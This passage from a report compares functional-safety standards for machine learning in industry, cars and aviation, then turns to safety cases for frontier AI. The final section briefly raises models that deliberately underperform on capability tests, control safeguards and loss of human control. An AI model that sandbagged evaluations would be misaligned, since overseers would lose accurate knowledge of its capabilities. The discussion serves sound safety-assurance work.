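However, the published text of TR 5469 differs from the passage, which appears to come from a draft. In the published version, training produces parameters that contain the knowledge, and a model combines them with new inputs. In any neural network, the layout is the model and the weights are the parameters. The new wording therefore no longer implies that a conventional program makes the decisions. The published version also defines "AI model", a term Ladkin had criticised the committee for leaving undefined. These changes answer much of the objection, whether or not the committee made them because of it.

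Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not adequately cover adaptive controllers still holds, but for a different reason. In the published table of classes and usage levels, only level D allows a system to keep learning while in use. NASA's network learned in flight and acted directly on the controls, so the table does not cover it. Elsewhere, the committee advises only that systems that learn while in use need very careful consideration at the other levels. According to a note, the diagram of the three stages also leaves out feedback loops.

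Excluding such systems may be sensible, since a system that keeps changing drifts from the behaviour that engineers tested. NASA flew with pilots on board over a nearly empty desert, and few factories or roads offer that much protection. But an engineer who needs an adaptive controller will find little help in TR 5469.

Ladkin suggests other terms for assessing learned components. A model is vague if the questions put to it have no sharply defined answers, accurate if its answers agree with the real world, and traceable if it can produce the reasoning behind them. A program that looks for anomalies in medical scans is vague, because "normal" has no exact boundary. It may still be accurate, and it is traceable if it can list the anatomical structures it found so that a doctor can check them. An adaptive controller has to be accurate on every input within its operating range, but an oracle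 only on the questions it receives from the rest of the system. Ladkin does not say how to turn these properties into levels of risk, and calls this the big question.

### What committee members say about the process

Committee drafts and minutes are mostly confidential, so outsiders depend on what members choose to say in public. Members' accounts are personal opinions, and Ladkin's are the most detailed and the most critical.

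In December 2021, Ladkin wrote to the safety engineers' mailing list that experts on AI and functional safety had appeared "out of the woodwork". Ladkin recalled introducing many of them to NASA's flight experiments, and knew of a few self-described experts who had known nothing about the technology two years earlier. Ladkin blamed large companies that want to be involved in a fashionable subject before they have worked with it, and wrote that "company shills get sent as placeholders". In March 2022, in *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, Ladkin doubted that many of the people drafting TR 5469 understood machine learning.

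Ladkin names no companies and gives no example of a company changing the text, so these messages are evidence of distrust within the committees but not of improper influence. Ladkin has a doctorate in an older, rule-based form of AI and claims no expertise in training neural networks. Some of Ladkin's own judgements about the technology have held up poorly. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022), Ladkin reported that senior AI researchers thought it quite possible that deep learning "does not work", citing the findings on underspecification and the order of training data. Those findings still matter for assurance, but deep learning's progress since then is evidence against the broader claim.

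The delays to TR 5469 are easier to confirm. In April 2021, members heard that the report was about to appear. A draft went out for review in June 2022, and that November Egawa and Mariani expected publication the following summer. Voting on the final draft ended in December 2023, and the report appeared the next month, almost three years after the first announcement. In Ladkin's words, the subject had turned out to be "a little more complicated than people thought".

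Revising IEC 61508 itself has taken much longer. IEC guidelines allow at most two years for a formal revision. By the end of 2021, the team for the software part had been meeting for seven years, and the team for the general and hardware parts for four. Neither team had officially started its revision, because members called all of this work preliminary. Ladkin complained that they kept adding material to a document that was already long and expensive, and would have preferred a much shorter standard that referred to 30 to 50 separate documents, one of which would cover AI.

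In January 2022, Andrew Banks told the mailing list that the ISO committee for road vehicles had started its own work on AI, using TR 5469 as an input. During the ballot on whether to begin, the United Kingdom asked for a one-year delay so that the AI committee could publish first. Banks explained the worry that "the 26262 crew" would get too excited and go their own way again. The request failed. TR 5469 still came out about 11 months before the road-vehicle committee's specification, ISO/PAS 8800, but only because the specification took nearly three years.

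Banks also disagreed with Ladkin's claim that Britain replaced an IEC report on safety and cybersecurity with its own document because the IEC report was so unsatisfactory. Banks had contributed to the British document and could not remember anyone mentioning the IEC report. Their disagreement is a good reason to treat even a well-informed member's account with caution.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the third edition

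ISO/IEC TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469. It is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements that a company must meet to claim it follows the document. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the work of a joint group from the AI committee and the IEC's functional safety committee. It covers the same three uses as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

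The specification has three parts. ISO and IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance, as projects in May 2024. Part 3 contains examples of application, and its committee draft closed for comment on 11 April 2026. National bodies comment on the content at this stage, so the examples could change considerably.

Just before the group met in Sydney in October 2025, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described its direction in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. Kindermann complained of people who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and thought the group should teach AI developers functional safety management, including how to manage requirements, track versions and prove that a concept is valid. Kindermann was more concerned that AI people did not understand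 safety work, which is compatible with Ladkin's earlier complaint that safety people did not understand AI.

Kindermann also raised liability. At present, an engineer who used AI in a safety function would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. One day, an engineer may have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. Kindermann reported that some colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for applications simpler than self-driving cars.

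TS 22440 matters more because of the third edition of IEC 61508. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026. Voting on the software part closed the same day. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027.

Under the draft general requirements that BSI released for comment, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only together with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The draft does not list Class III software, although developers may use integrity levels for the hardware that runs it. The draft of the software part mentions Classes II and III but does not make clear whether the standard applies to them.

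If the published edition keeps this approach, assessors will no longer have to argue about what "fault correction" meant in 2010. A developer who wants to use a network in a SIL 2 function will instead have to show that the network belongs in Class II and then meet TS 22440. This gives learned components a possible route to approval, but developers cannot complete it until the TS 22440 requirements are final. The difficulty of separating Class II from Class III will also matter more, because the classification will determine whether a network can take this route.

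The new edition partly follows Ladkin's preference for separate documents. It refers readers to other documents on AI and formal methods, but the committee moved an existing specification on software with a long operating record into the main text.

### Why cars needed a standard for harm without a fault

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Engineers using it consider what could happen if a function such as braking malfunctions. They rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. ISO 26262 never mentions AI, and for that reason alone *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* concludes that the standard allows it. The paper found no other safety standard that does.

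This silence is not much help with a learned component, because the most worrying failures may involve no malfunction. On 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin summarises the investigation's findings in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. The sensors detected the woman and her bicycle, but in the last five seconds the software kept changing how it classified them. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, and its own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

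Engineers would not have found this danger by looking for broken sensors or corrupted memory, because the sensors worked and the software did what its developers had built it to do. They could call the design itself defective, but ISO 26262 takes the intended function as its starting point and covers how the car might fail to carry it out.

ISO published ISO 21448 in 2022 to deal with systems that behave dangerously even when they are working correctly. Engineers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that cause this behavior. Low sun in the camera is one example, and a person pushing a bicycle could be another. Engineers also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well.

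The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers address known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They also test the car widely to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, and handle any they find in the same way. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though they cannot list the scenarios they have missed. Developers of novelty detectors face the same problem.

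ISO 21448 also changes which components deserve attention. Under ISO 26262, engineers may decide that a malfunction in some component poses too little risk to need an ASIL, and that ordinary quality management is enough. If that component is part of the perception system, its normal limitations may still contribute to a crash, so engineers who analyse only malfunctions could overlook it.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

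ISO 21448 has an annex on machine learning, but most of the standard concerns the behaviour of the whole function. Engineers who find that a car fails to recognise people with bicycles still have to decide what to do about the neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers this work. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must review within a few years.

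ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a vehicle's AI components. Engineers translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI system, then choose a technology and architecture. They treat each data set as a safety-related product with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. They also analyse the causes of the AI system's errors, monitor it after release, and write an argument that it meets its safety requirements.

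The documents overlap, but a single detector shows how their emphasis differs:

| Document | Problem with the pedestrian detector | What the engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A memory fault erases a detection | Detect the fault and bring the car to a safe state |
| ISO 21448 | The detector works as built but does not recognise people pushing bicycles | Find the condition, then improve the function or restrict its use |
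| ISO/PAS 8800 | The training data contain too few people pushing bicycles | Set requirements for the data, correct the data, retrain and verify the network |

The most useful addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is its treatment of data. If the training examples act as the specification of a learned component, reviewing the data set serves some of the same purposes as reviewing requirements does for conventional software. An assessor can ask who decided which pedestrians to include and whether anyone checked the labels. But as with TR 5469, developers have to propose and defend their own acceptance criteria, so a company can follow every step of ISO/PAS 8800 and still disagree with its assessor about how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

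### UL 4600 and the choice of methods

UL, an American safety organisation, took another approach with UL 4600, which it first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles. Koopman led the drafting. A company that follows UL 4600 has to produce a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether the case is complete and well supported. The standard lists many topics that the company has to address, such as unusual road users, sensor faults, maintenance and software changes. It does not prescribe training methods, testing methods or a number of test miles.

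Braband and Schäbe observed that the 2019 draft covers what to argue but not how to argue it. They quote its preface: "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." The draft was meant to let different assessors judge in a repeatable way how thorough a safety case is.

Engineers used to IEC 61508 may find this unsatisfying. Its tables list the techniques an assessor will expect at SIL 3, while a UL 4600 assessor may receive a long, well-organised argument based on weak evidence. UL 4600's lists help an assessor notice that a company has not considered, for example, people pushing bicycles. They are less helpful for judging a company's claim that 2,000 test pictures of such people are enough.

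A committee needs evidence to decide which techniques to put in a table. Johansson and Koopman found that even for conventional software, nobody knows how much each required activity contributes to safety. Learned components also lack a long record of use that could guide the choice. A committee that lists methods too early may leave companies stuck with ones that do not work, but marking the whole technology as not recommended may keep out a system that would save lives. UL 4600 avoids both mistakes, but it leaves the decision to the company and its assessor, who have no more evidence than the committee had.

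Safety engineers disagree among themselves about which of these approaches to use, and machine learning researchers have played little part in the debate. The choice can change the outcome of a particular product's assessment. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an assessor who reads the AI row broadly could object to a learned obstacle detector at SIL 2 before looking at any test results, whereas an assessor using UL 4600 would have to read the company's argument first.

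## What has the aviation committee accepted, and what has it left out?

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the aviation industry's standards, set up a committee that works only on AI. SAE calls it G-34 and EUROCAE calls it WG-114. Its members come from industry, regulators and universities, and its two chairs work for Airbus and Thales. The members have to agree on one document that a machine learning team can follow and a certification authority can accept.

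### The Statement of Concerns

The committee began by working out where the existing rules fail. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), subtitled "Statement of Concerns", spends 61 pages comparing the standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the usual way of developing machine learning. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the committee reduced the conflict to three assumptions in those standards:

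- Engineers design from knowledge, which they write down as requirements and models. A machine learning team designs from data.
- People design software and hardware so that other people can understand and audit them. Nobody can directly understand the design of a complex trained network.
- Source code traces back to requirements, as under DO-178C. Nobody can directly trace a network's weights to what the network is for.

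Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe two further concerns. First, developers train a network on powerful computers, and converting it to run on a small avionics processor can change its answers. Second, conventional systems have to work with the network even though engineers can describe its quality only in probabilities. If a network locates the runway to within five metres on 99 percent of approaches, somebody has to decide what the autopilot does on the other 1 percent. The FAA and the European regulator, EASA, endorsed the committee's concerns.

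Another supposed difference, determinism, is mostly a matter of vocabulary. A network with fixed weights does the same calculation every time it receives the same picture, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that its outputs are not random. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. The real difficulty is that engineers cannot tell from a requirement which pictures a network will get wrong.

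### The machine learning constituent

The committee's main invention is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Engineers assess it as a single unit. In a runway detector, the constituent might include a program that crops the camera image, the network that finds the runway's corners, and a program that converts the corners into a position.

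The new rules in the draft standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324, apply only at the level of this unit. Engineers analyse the aircraft's hazards and write system requirements above that level much as before, and they still use DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware below it.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The draft has two Vs, which form a W. In the first, developers write requirements for the constituent, collect and prepare data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they turn the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft and test the result.

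Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers cannot check the conversion one item at a time. If a graphics processor runs the network while another processor prepares the images, each could pass its own tests while the two together give different answers from the trained model. Developers therefore have to compare the complete constituent with the trained model.

Developers must show that the data sets, the data processing and the trained model each meet written requirements, but they do not have to justify individual weights. The number of objectives they must meet depends on how badly a failure would affect safety.

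### What the limit to level C excludes

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. It excludes reinforcement learning and networks that adapt in flight, such as the one NASA flew in an F-15. It leaves information security and human factors to separate subgroups. It also goes no higher than design assurance level C, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems.

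Aviation engineers choose the level from the worst effect that a failure could have. On a large passenger aircraft, the levels correspond to these effects:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | In the first issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | No |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | No |
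| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |

The rates apply to the failure of a whole function, not just of its software. On an airliner, the limit excludes engine control, automatic landing in thick fog, and the computers that move the control surfaces. A runway detector that helps pilots check their position in clear weather might qualify, because they can look out of the window, but it could not guide a landing in fog.

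The committee presents the limit as a precaution against the unknowns of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its members have not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. The amount of testing required is another reason to stop at C. Under the 3/p rule, 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need one year without a failure to support a rate of one in 100,000 hours, but 10,000 years without one to support a rate of one in a billion.

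However, the limit applies to the assurance level, which depends on both the harm a failure could cause and the type of aircraft, as EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains. A component whose failure would be catastrophic requires level A on a large passenger aircraft, but may require only level C on many small private ones. A learned component that could cause a fatal crash could therefore fall within the first issue if the aircraft were small enough.

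Safeguards around a network may not widen the scope much. Conventional rules let engineers develop a component to a lower assurance level than its function requires if an independent component can prevent the accident. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. They do not discuss whether a separately verified guard would justify a lower level. That question matters a great deal for the guarded architecture that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

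### Safety as performance at thresholds

In its presentation to the FAA, the committee wrote that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", a surprising claim from certification specialists. Khlaaf and Kroll both warn against treating a component's performance as proof of safety. The quotation comes from a slide about the seventh draft, so the standard itself may be worded differently.

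The committee also says on its slides that engineers still have to analyse hazards and that system requirements determine the necessary performance. If a hazard analysis allows a landing aid to report a wrong position once in 10,000 approaches, testing the network against that figure is ordinary verification. The sentence is defensible as a description of how to accept a component after somebody has worked out what the aircraft needs from it, but it would be wrong as a definition of safety, because a network can meet a badly chosen threshold.

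According to the same presentation, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This seems incompatible with accepting errors, unless "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including its permitted error rate. A detector that is allowed to miss one runway in 1,000 and misses one in 2,000 would then be correct, even though it still makes errors.

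A detector can meet a single overall limit and still have a dangerous weakness, such as missing a tenth of snow-covered runways. Engineers can set a separate limit for snow, but only if they know that snow matters. They also need enough pictures for each condition. To support a miss rate below one in 1,000 in each of 50 conditions, they need 3,000 pictures per condition, or 150,000 in total, with no misses.

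The certification engineers conceded more in principle than the machine learning researchers did. They gave up tracing every part of the trained model to a requirement, and they accepted a component that no reviewer can read and whose errors nobody intends to fix individually.

Machine learning developers gave up more in practice. They have to write requirements before training, document their data and freeze the model. Before installing a new version, even if it scores better, they have to assess what the change affects. They also cannot use learned components in the most critical functions, where such components might be most valuable. These restrictions probably made the certification engineers' concession possible, since members who could not agree on levels A and B could still agree on C and D.

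### EASA's learning assurance

EASA has tried to write general guidance before approving the first AI applications. It published an AI roadmap in 2020 and a second version in 2023, along with concept papers on what it expects from applicants. It sorts AI applications by the role they leave to people. Level 1 is assistance to a person, level 2 is teams of people and AI, and level 3 is advanced automation. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to D, so a level 1 assistant could still be too safety-critical for EASA to accept.

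The central idea is learning assurance, which requires developers to show, with enough confidence for the application, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with disturbances, and generalise to inputs that were not in its training data.

As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers check that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the operational domain. They test the model on independent data and keep records that let an auditor trace a particular version of the model back through training to the original data. These records restore a kind of traceability by showing how a network was produced, but they don't show why it has a particular weight.

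EASA also requires explanations for engineers, who need to understand the model well enough to find faults in it, and for pilots, who need to know in time whether to rely on its advice. Developers might supply a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. When developers cannot fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

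### Generalisation bounds as evidence

One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA had explored learning assurance with Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, in two studies of neural networks. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) credits the first study, from 2020, with the W-shaped process. The studies also offered generalisation bounds as a way to argue that a network will work on untested inputs.

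Vidot and colleagues give the general form. Let r be the network's error rate over all the inputs it could receive, and let r̂ be its error rate on n training examples. A bound has the form

P(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, for example 0.05. The margin ε grows with the model's complexity and shrinks as n increases. Nobody can measure r directly, but a developer who knows r̂ and ε can put an upper limit on it.

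The simplest version counts the networks that training could have produced. If there are N of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one satisfies

r ≤ r̂ + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The term ln N accounts for choosing the network after seeing the examples. With enough networks to choose from, one may fit the examples well by luck.

The bound is very loose even for a tiny network. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have about 13,300 weights each. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, ln N is about 295,000. With a million training examples and a δ of 0.05, ε is 0.38. A network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong 38 percent of the time without violating the bound. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 1.5 billion examples. For a network with ten million weights and a million examples, the margin is about 1,050 percentage points,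 so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

Counting every possible setting of the weights is the crudest method. Vidot and colleagues also describe PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to a weighted combination of models. The developer chooses the weighting before training, and the margin depends on how far training changes it. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds* (2017) for networks that distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For one of them, the bound on the error rate was 16.1 percent, and the measured rate on test pictures was 3.4 percent. This was an advance because the bound was below 100 percent for a network with far more weights than training examples. But the bound was nearly five times the measured rate, and the task was much easier than finding a runway.

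Held-out data give a far tighter margin. If the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test examples, N is 1, and a million independent examples give a margin of 0.12 percentage points instead of 38. The formula also shows how much the margin widens when developers reuse a test set. With 10,000 test pictures, the margin is 1.2 points for one network and 1.9 points for the best of 100 networks trained without those pictures.

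These figures all depend on the i.i.d. assumption, so a tight bound calculated from data on airports in southern Europe does not apply to a snowy runway in Norway. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet LM-04 with extensive testing and theory. For large networks, almost all of the evidence will have to come from testing.

### The FAA's objection

The FAA started from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with less critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and plans to approve fixed models first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers and developers remain accountable for it.

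Collins Aerospace provided an early test with a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The network belongs at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins described the network's operational domain, training data and test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The agreement is in an approved Issue Paper, a document that settles a new certification question for a particular project.

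*Finding Common Ground*, which Cofer of Collins wrote with two others, presents the project as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning. The project does show this for an easy case. The network imitates an algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like. A runway detector has no such algorithm to check against, so its developers depend on people to label the pictures correctly.

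The FAA's main concern about ARP6983/ED-324 is that it emphasises the development process over the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties and then show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include expected error, statistical confidence in the outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, and behaviour inside and outside the operational domain. Applicants also have to show that their data cover the full range of valid inputs.

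On this point the regulator is closer to machine learning researchers than to the tradition of DO-178C, and for a good reason. The new process for learned components has no record like that of DO-178B and DO-178C, so following it carefully is weaker evidence. But an expected error calculated from poor test data is also weak evidence, and the draft's data requirements are meant to prevent that.

### The ballots and the status in late 2026

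SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That total does not separate corrections of wording from objections to the approach, so it cannot be used to measure opposition. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August 2025, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. At EUROCAE's symposium in April 2026, a panel titled "The first AI Standard is on its Way" discussed the draft. EUROCAE (2026) reported that the panellists thought the draft accommodated "the adaptive and data-driven nature of AI", although the first issue excludes systems that adapt in use.

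The target date for publishing ED-324 has moved repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. The committee's August presentation gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report gave the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The committee has also changed the document's name. EUROCAE used to call it a "process standard" for products "implementing AI", and StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it as AS6983, where AS is SAE's prefix for an aerospace standard. It is now a set of "considerations" for machine learning, with the SAE prefix ARP, for "aerospace recommended practice". The change from AI to machine learning narrows the subject, but the other changes don't necessarily weaken the document. DO-178C also has "considerations" in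 its title, and regulators can accept a recommended practice as a way to comply with their rules.

EASA is concerned that the delays will affect its own rules. In November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, it published a first proposal covering AI assistance and teams of people and AI. The proposal refers to the committee's unfinished draft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

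Until the rules and the standard are ready, manufacturers must negotiate the evidence project by project, through Issue Papers in the United States and similar documents in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a company may have to do much of the work twice if the two regulators do not agree. EASA has set conditions for recognising the standard, including that it cover both aircraft and air traffic systems and draw on experience from several kinds of application.

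EASA has begun to explore applications well beyond the scope of the committee's first issue. In June 2026 it released a proposed concept paper on reinforcement learning and advanced automation for comment. Some of these applications could operate with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue, and its report on what the current draft would need to cover it is due in June 2027.

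## Do safety cases carry over to frontier AI?

Developers of frontier models have no standard like DO-178C that specifies what evidence to collect before a release. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have urged them to write safety cases instead, as operators of nuclear plants and railways do and as UL 4600 requires for self-driving cars. Some safety engineers welcome the idea but think the resulting safety cases do not follow their method. Others have long distrusted safety cases, even for conventional machinery.

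### Four kinds of argument

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases*, an early and influential proposal. They consider only catastrophes, such as events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a limit such as 0.1 percent. Their procedure follows the pattern of FMEA. Developers describe the whole system of models, software and staff, list the outcomes they have to prevent, examine each part on its own, and then examine how the parts could cause harm together.

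Developers can argue for safety in four ways:

- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control.** The model might be able to cause one, but the safeguards around it prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause one but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

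Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases for future models. It considered capability tests sufficient for the models of the time, because those models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Models have since improved a great deal, so this reasoning now applies to fewer of them.

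Companies had already begun to publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained what a safety case would add. A framework is a company's policy for all its models, while a safety case concerns one system. In a safety case, the company also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

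Buhl and colleagues think safety cases may suit frontier AI better than detailed rules, because nobody yet knows which practices reliably reduce the risk and rules are slow to change. They concede that outsiders can check compliance with a rule more easily than judge a long technical argument, and that giving regulators more discretion leaves them more room to favour a company.

### The inability argument step by step

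Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Their main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Developers support it in five steps:

1. They choose risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
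2. They choose proxy tasks, which are practical to test and should predict success in a real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
3. They set a threshold by finding out how non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices perform on the same tasks without the model. The model must not raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.
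4. They test the model alone, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to volunteers.
5. They show that the tests brought out the model's full ability. For the most demanding risk models, evaluators give it tools such as a web browser, refine their instructions, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of solved tasks.

Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason why part of the argument might fail. They list several:

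| Part of the argument | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
| Risk models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | Evaluators under commercial pressure choose tasks the model does badly on |
| Threshold | Volunteers lack the motivation of real attackers |
| Full ability | A hostile state has better training examples than the evaluators |
| Full ability | The model deliberately does badly |

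They also recommend starting with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That reasoning is sound for human attackers but less certain for language models, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

The template treats every claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions use probabilities. Small doubts about individual claims could then add up to serious doubt about the whole case. If a case depends on ten claims, reviewers are 95 percent confident in each, and the possible errors are independent, they can be only about 60 percent confident that all ten are true. If at most one claim can be false, the figure drops to 50 percent, the lowest possible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to carry such doubts up to the main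 claim.

A safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to below one in 10 million per year. Capability tests cannot support such a figure directly. Even if wrongly arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities would lead to such an event only once in 1,000 years, the company would have to be 99.99 percent sure that its argument was right to meet this limit.

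Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, wants companies to give numbers anyway. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), MIRI reviews five frameworks and complains that companies almost never state how much risk remains after their safeguards. MIRI predicts that the companies' estimates would be poorly justified, but that outsiders could at least criticise them.

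### Cases written only at deployment

The most detailed criticism from safety engineering is *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York published in March 2026. They first object that AI researchers write safety cases about the finished model. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm. Testing the engine against bird strikes is one step among many. Developers who make an inability argument, by contrast, claim that a model is safe because they looked for dangerous abilities at the end of development and found none.

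Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. A company might record that it considered the dangers of a new design before building it, or that it removed material about biological weapons from the training data.

Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment, but they think developers could adapt their approach to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues mention that engineers in some fields begin a safety case before development. So the AI researchers do not reject the principle, but their worked examples mostly leave it out. The omission matters because if a company discovers a danger only after training, it has already paid for the model and has a strong incentive to find an argument for releasing it. Someone could also steal the model, or staff could misuse it, before release.

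The comparison with an engine is limited because engineers can usually calculate how a thicker blade will change an engine's behaviour, while AI developers find out what most training decisions did by testing the model afterwards. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of designing them. Even a company that removed the material on biological weapons from its training data would have to test whether the model had learned the subject from other sources. Development records would help reviewers see which precautions the company took, but reviewers would still need test results to judge whether the precautions worked.

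### A claim without an argument

The second objection concerns claim C2.2 in the cyber template, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template supports the claim with evidence that the company monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues point out that no argument connects this evidence to the claim.

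The missing argument matters because the three items show only that the company would respond to a new attack, not that it would respond before the attack did unacceptable harm. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap, listing as defeaters that harm could happen faster than a company can react and that companies have strong incentives not to shut down a product. Monitoring may also come too late for a model that anyone can download, since the company cannot recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues leave these problems for a full safety case to solve.

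The objection is less convincing as a complaint about notation. The lowest-level goals in Feakins and colleagues' own example also rest directly on evidence. A claim can stand without further argument if a document establishes it, as a test report establishes a test score. C2.2 is a prediction about future attackers, so it needs further argument.

### Borrowed authority

Clymer and Buhl both introduce safety cases by mentioning the industries that use them. Feakins and colleagues accept that use as a reason to adopt safety cases for AI only if AI researchers also adopt those industries' methods. Otherwise, they suggest, researchers should describe their work differently, for example as presenting evidence about a system at deployment.

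Feakins and colleagues give several examples of ideas that would surprise a safety engineer. In one, Clymer and colleagues propose turning safety cases into "hard standards" where appropriate. British regulators use safety cases partly because fixed rules did not make companies think about the dangers of their own plants, so fixed standards could bring back that problem. Another example is the suggestion that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

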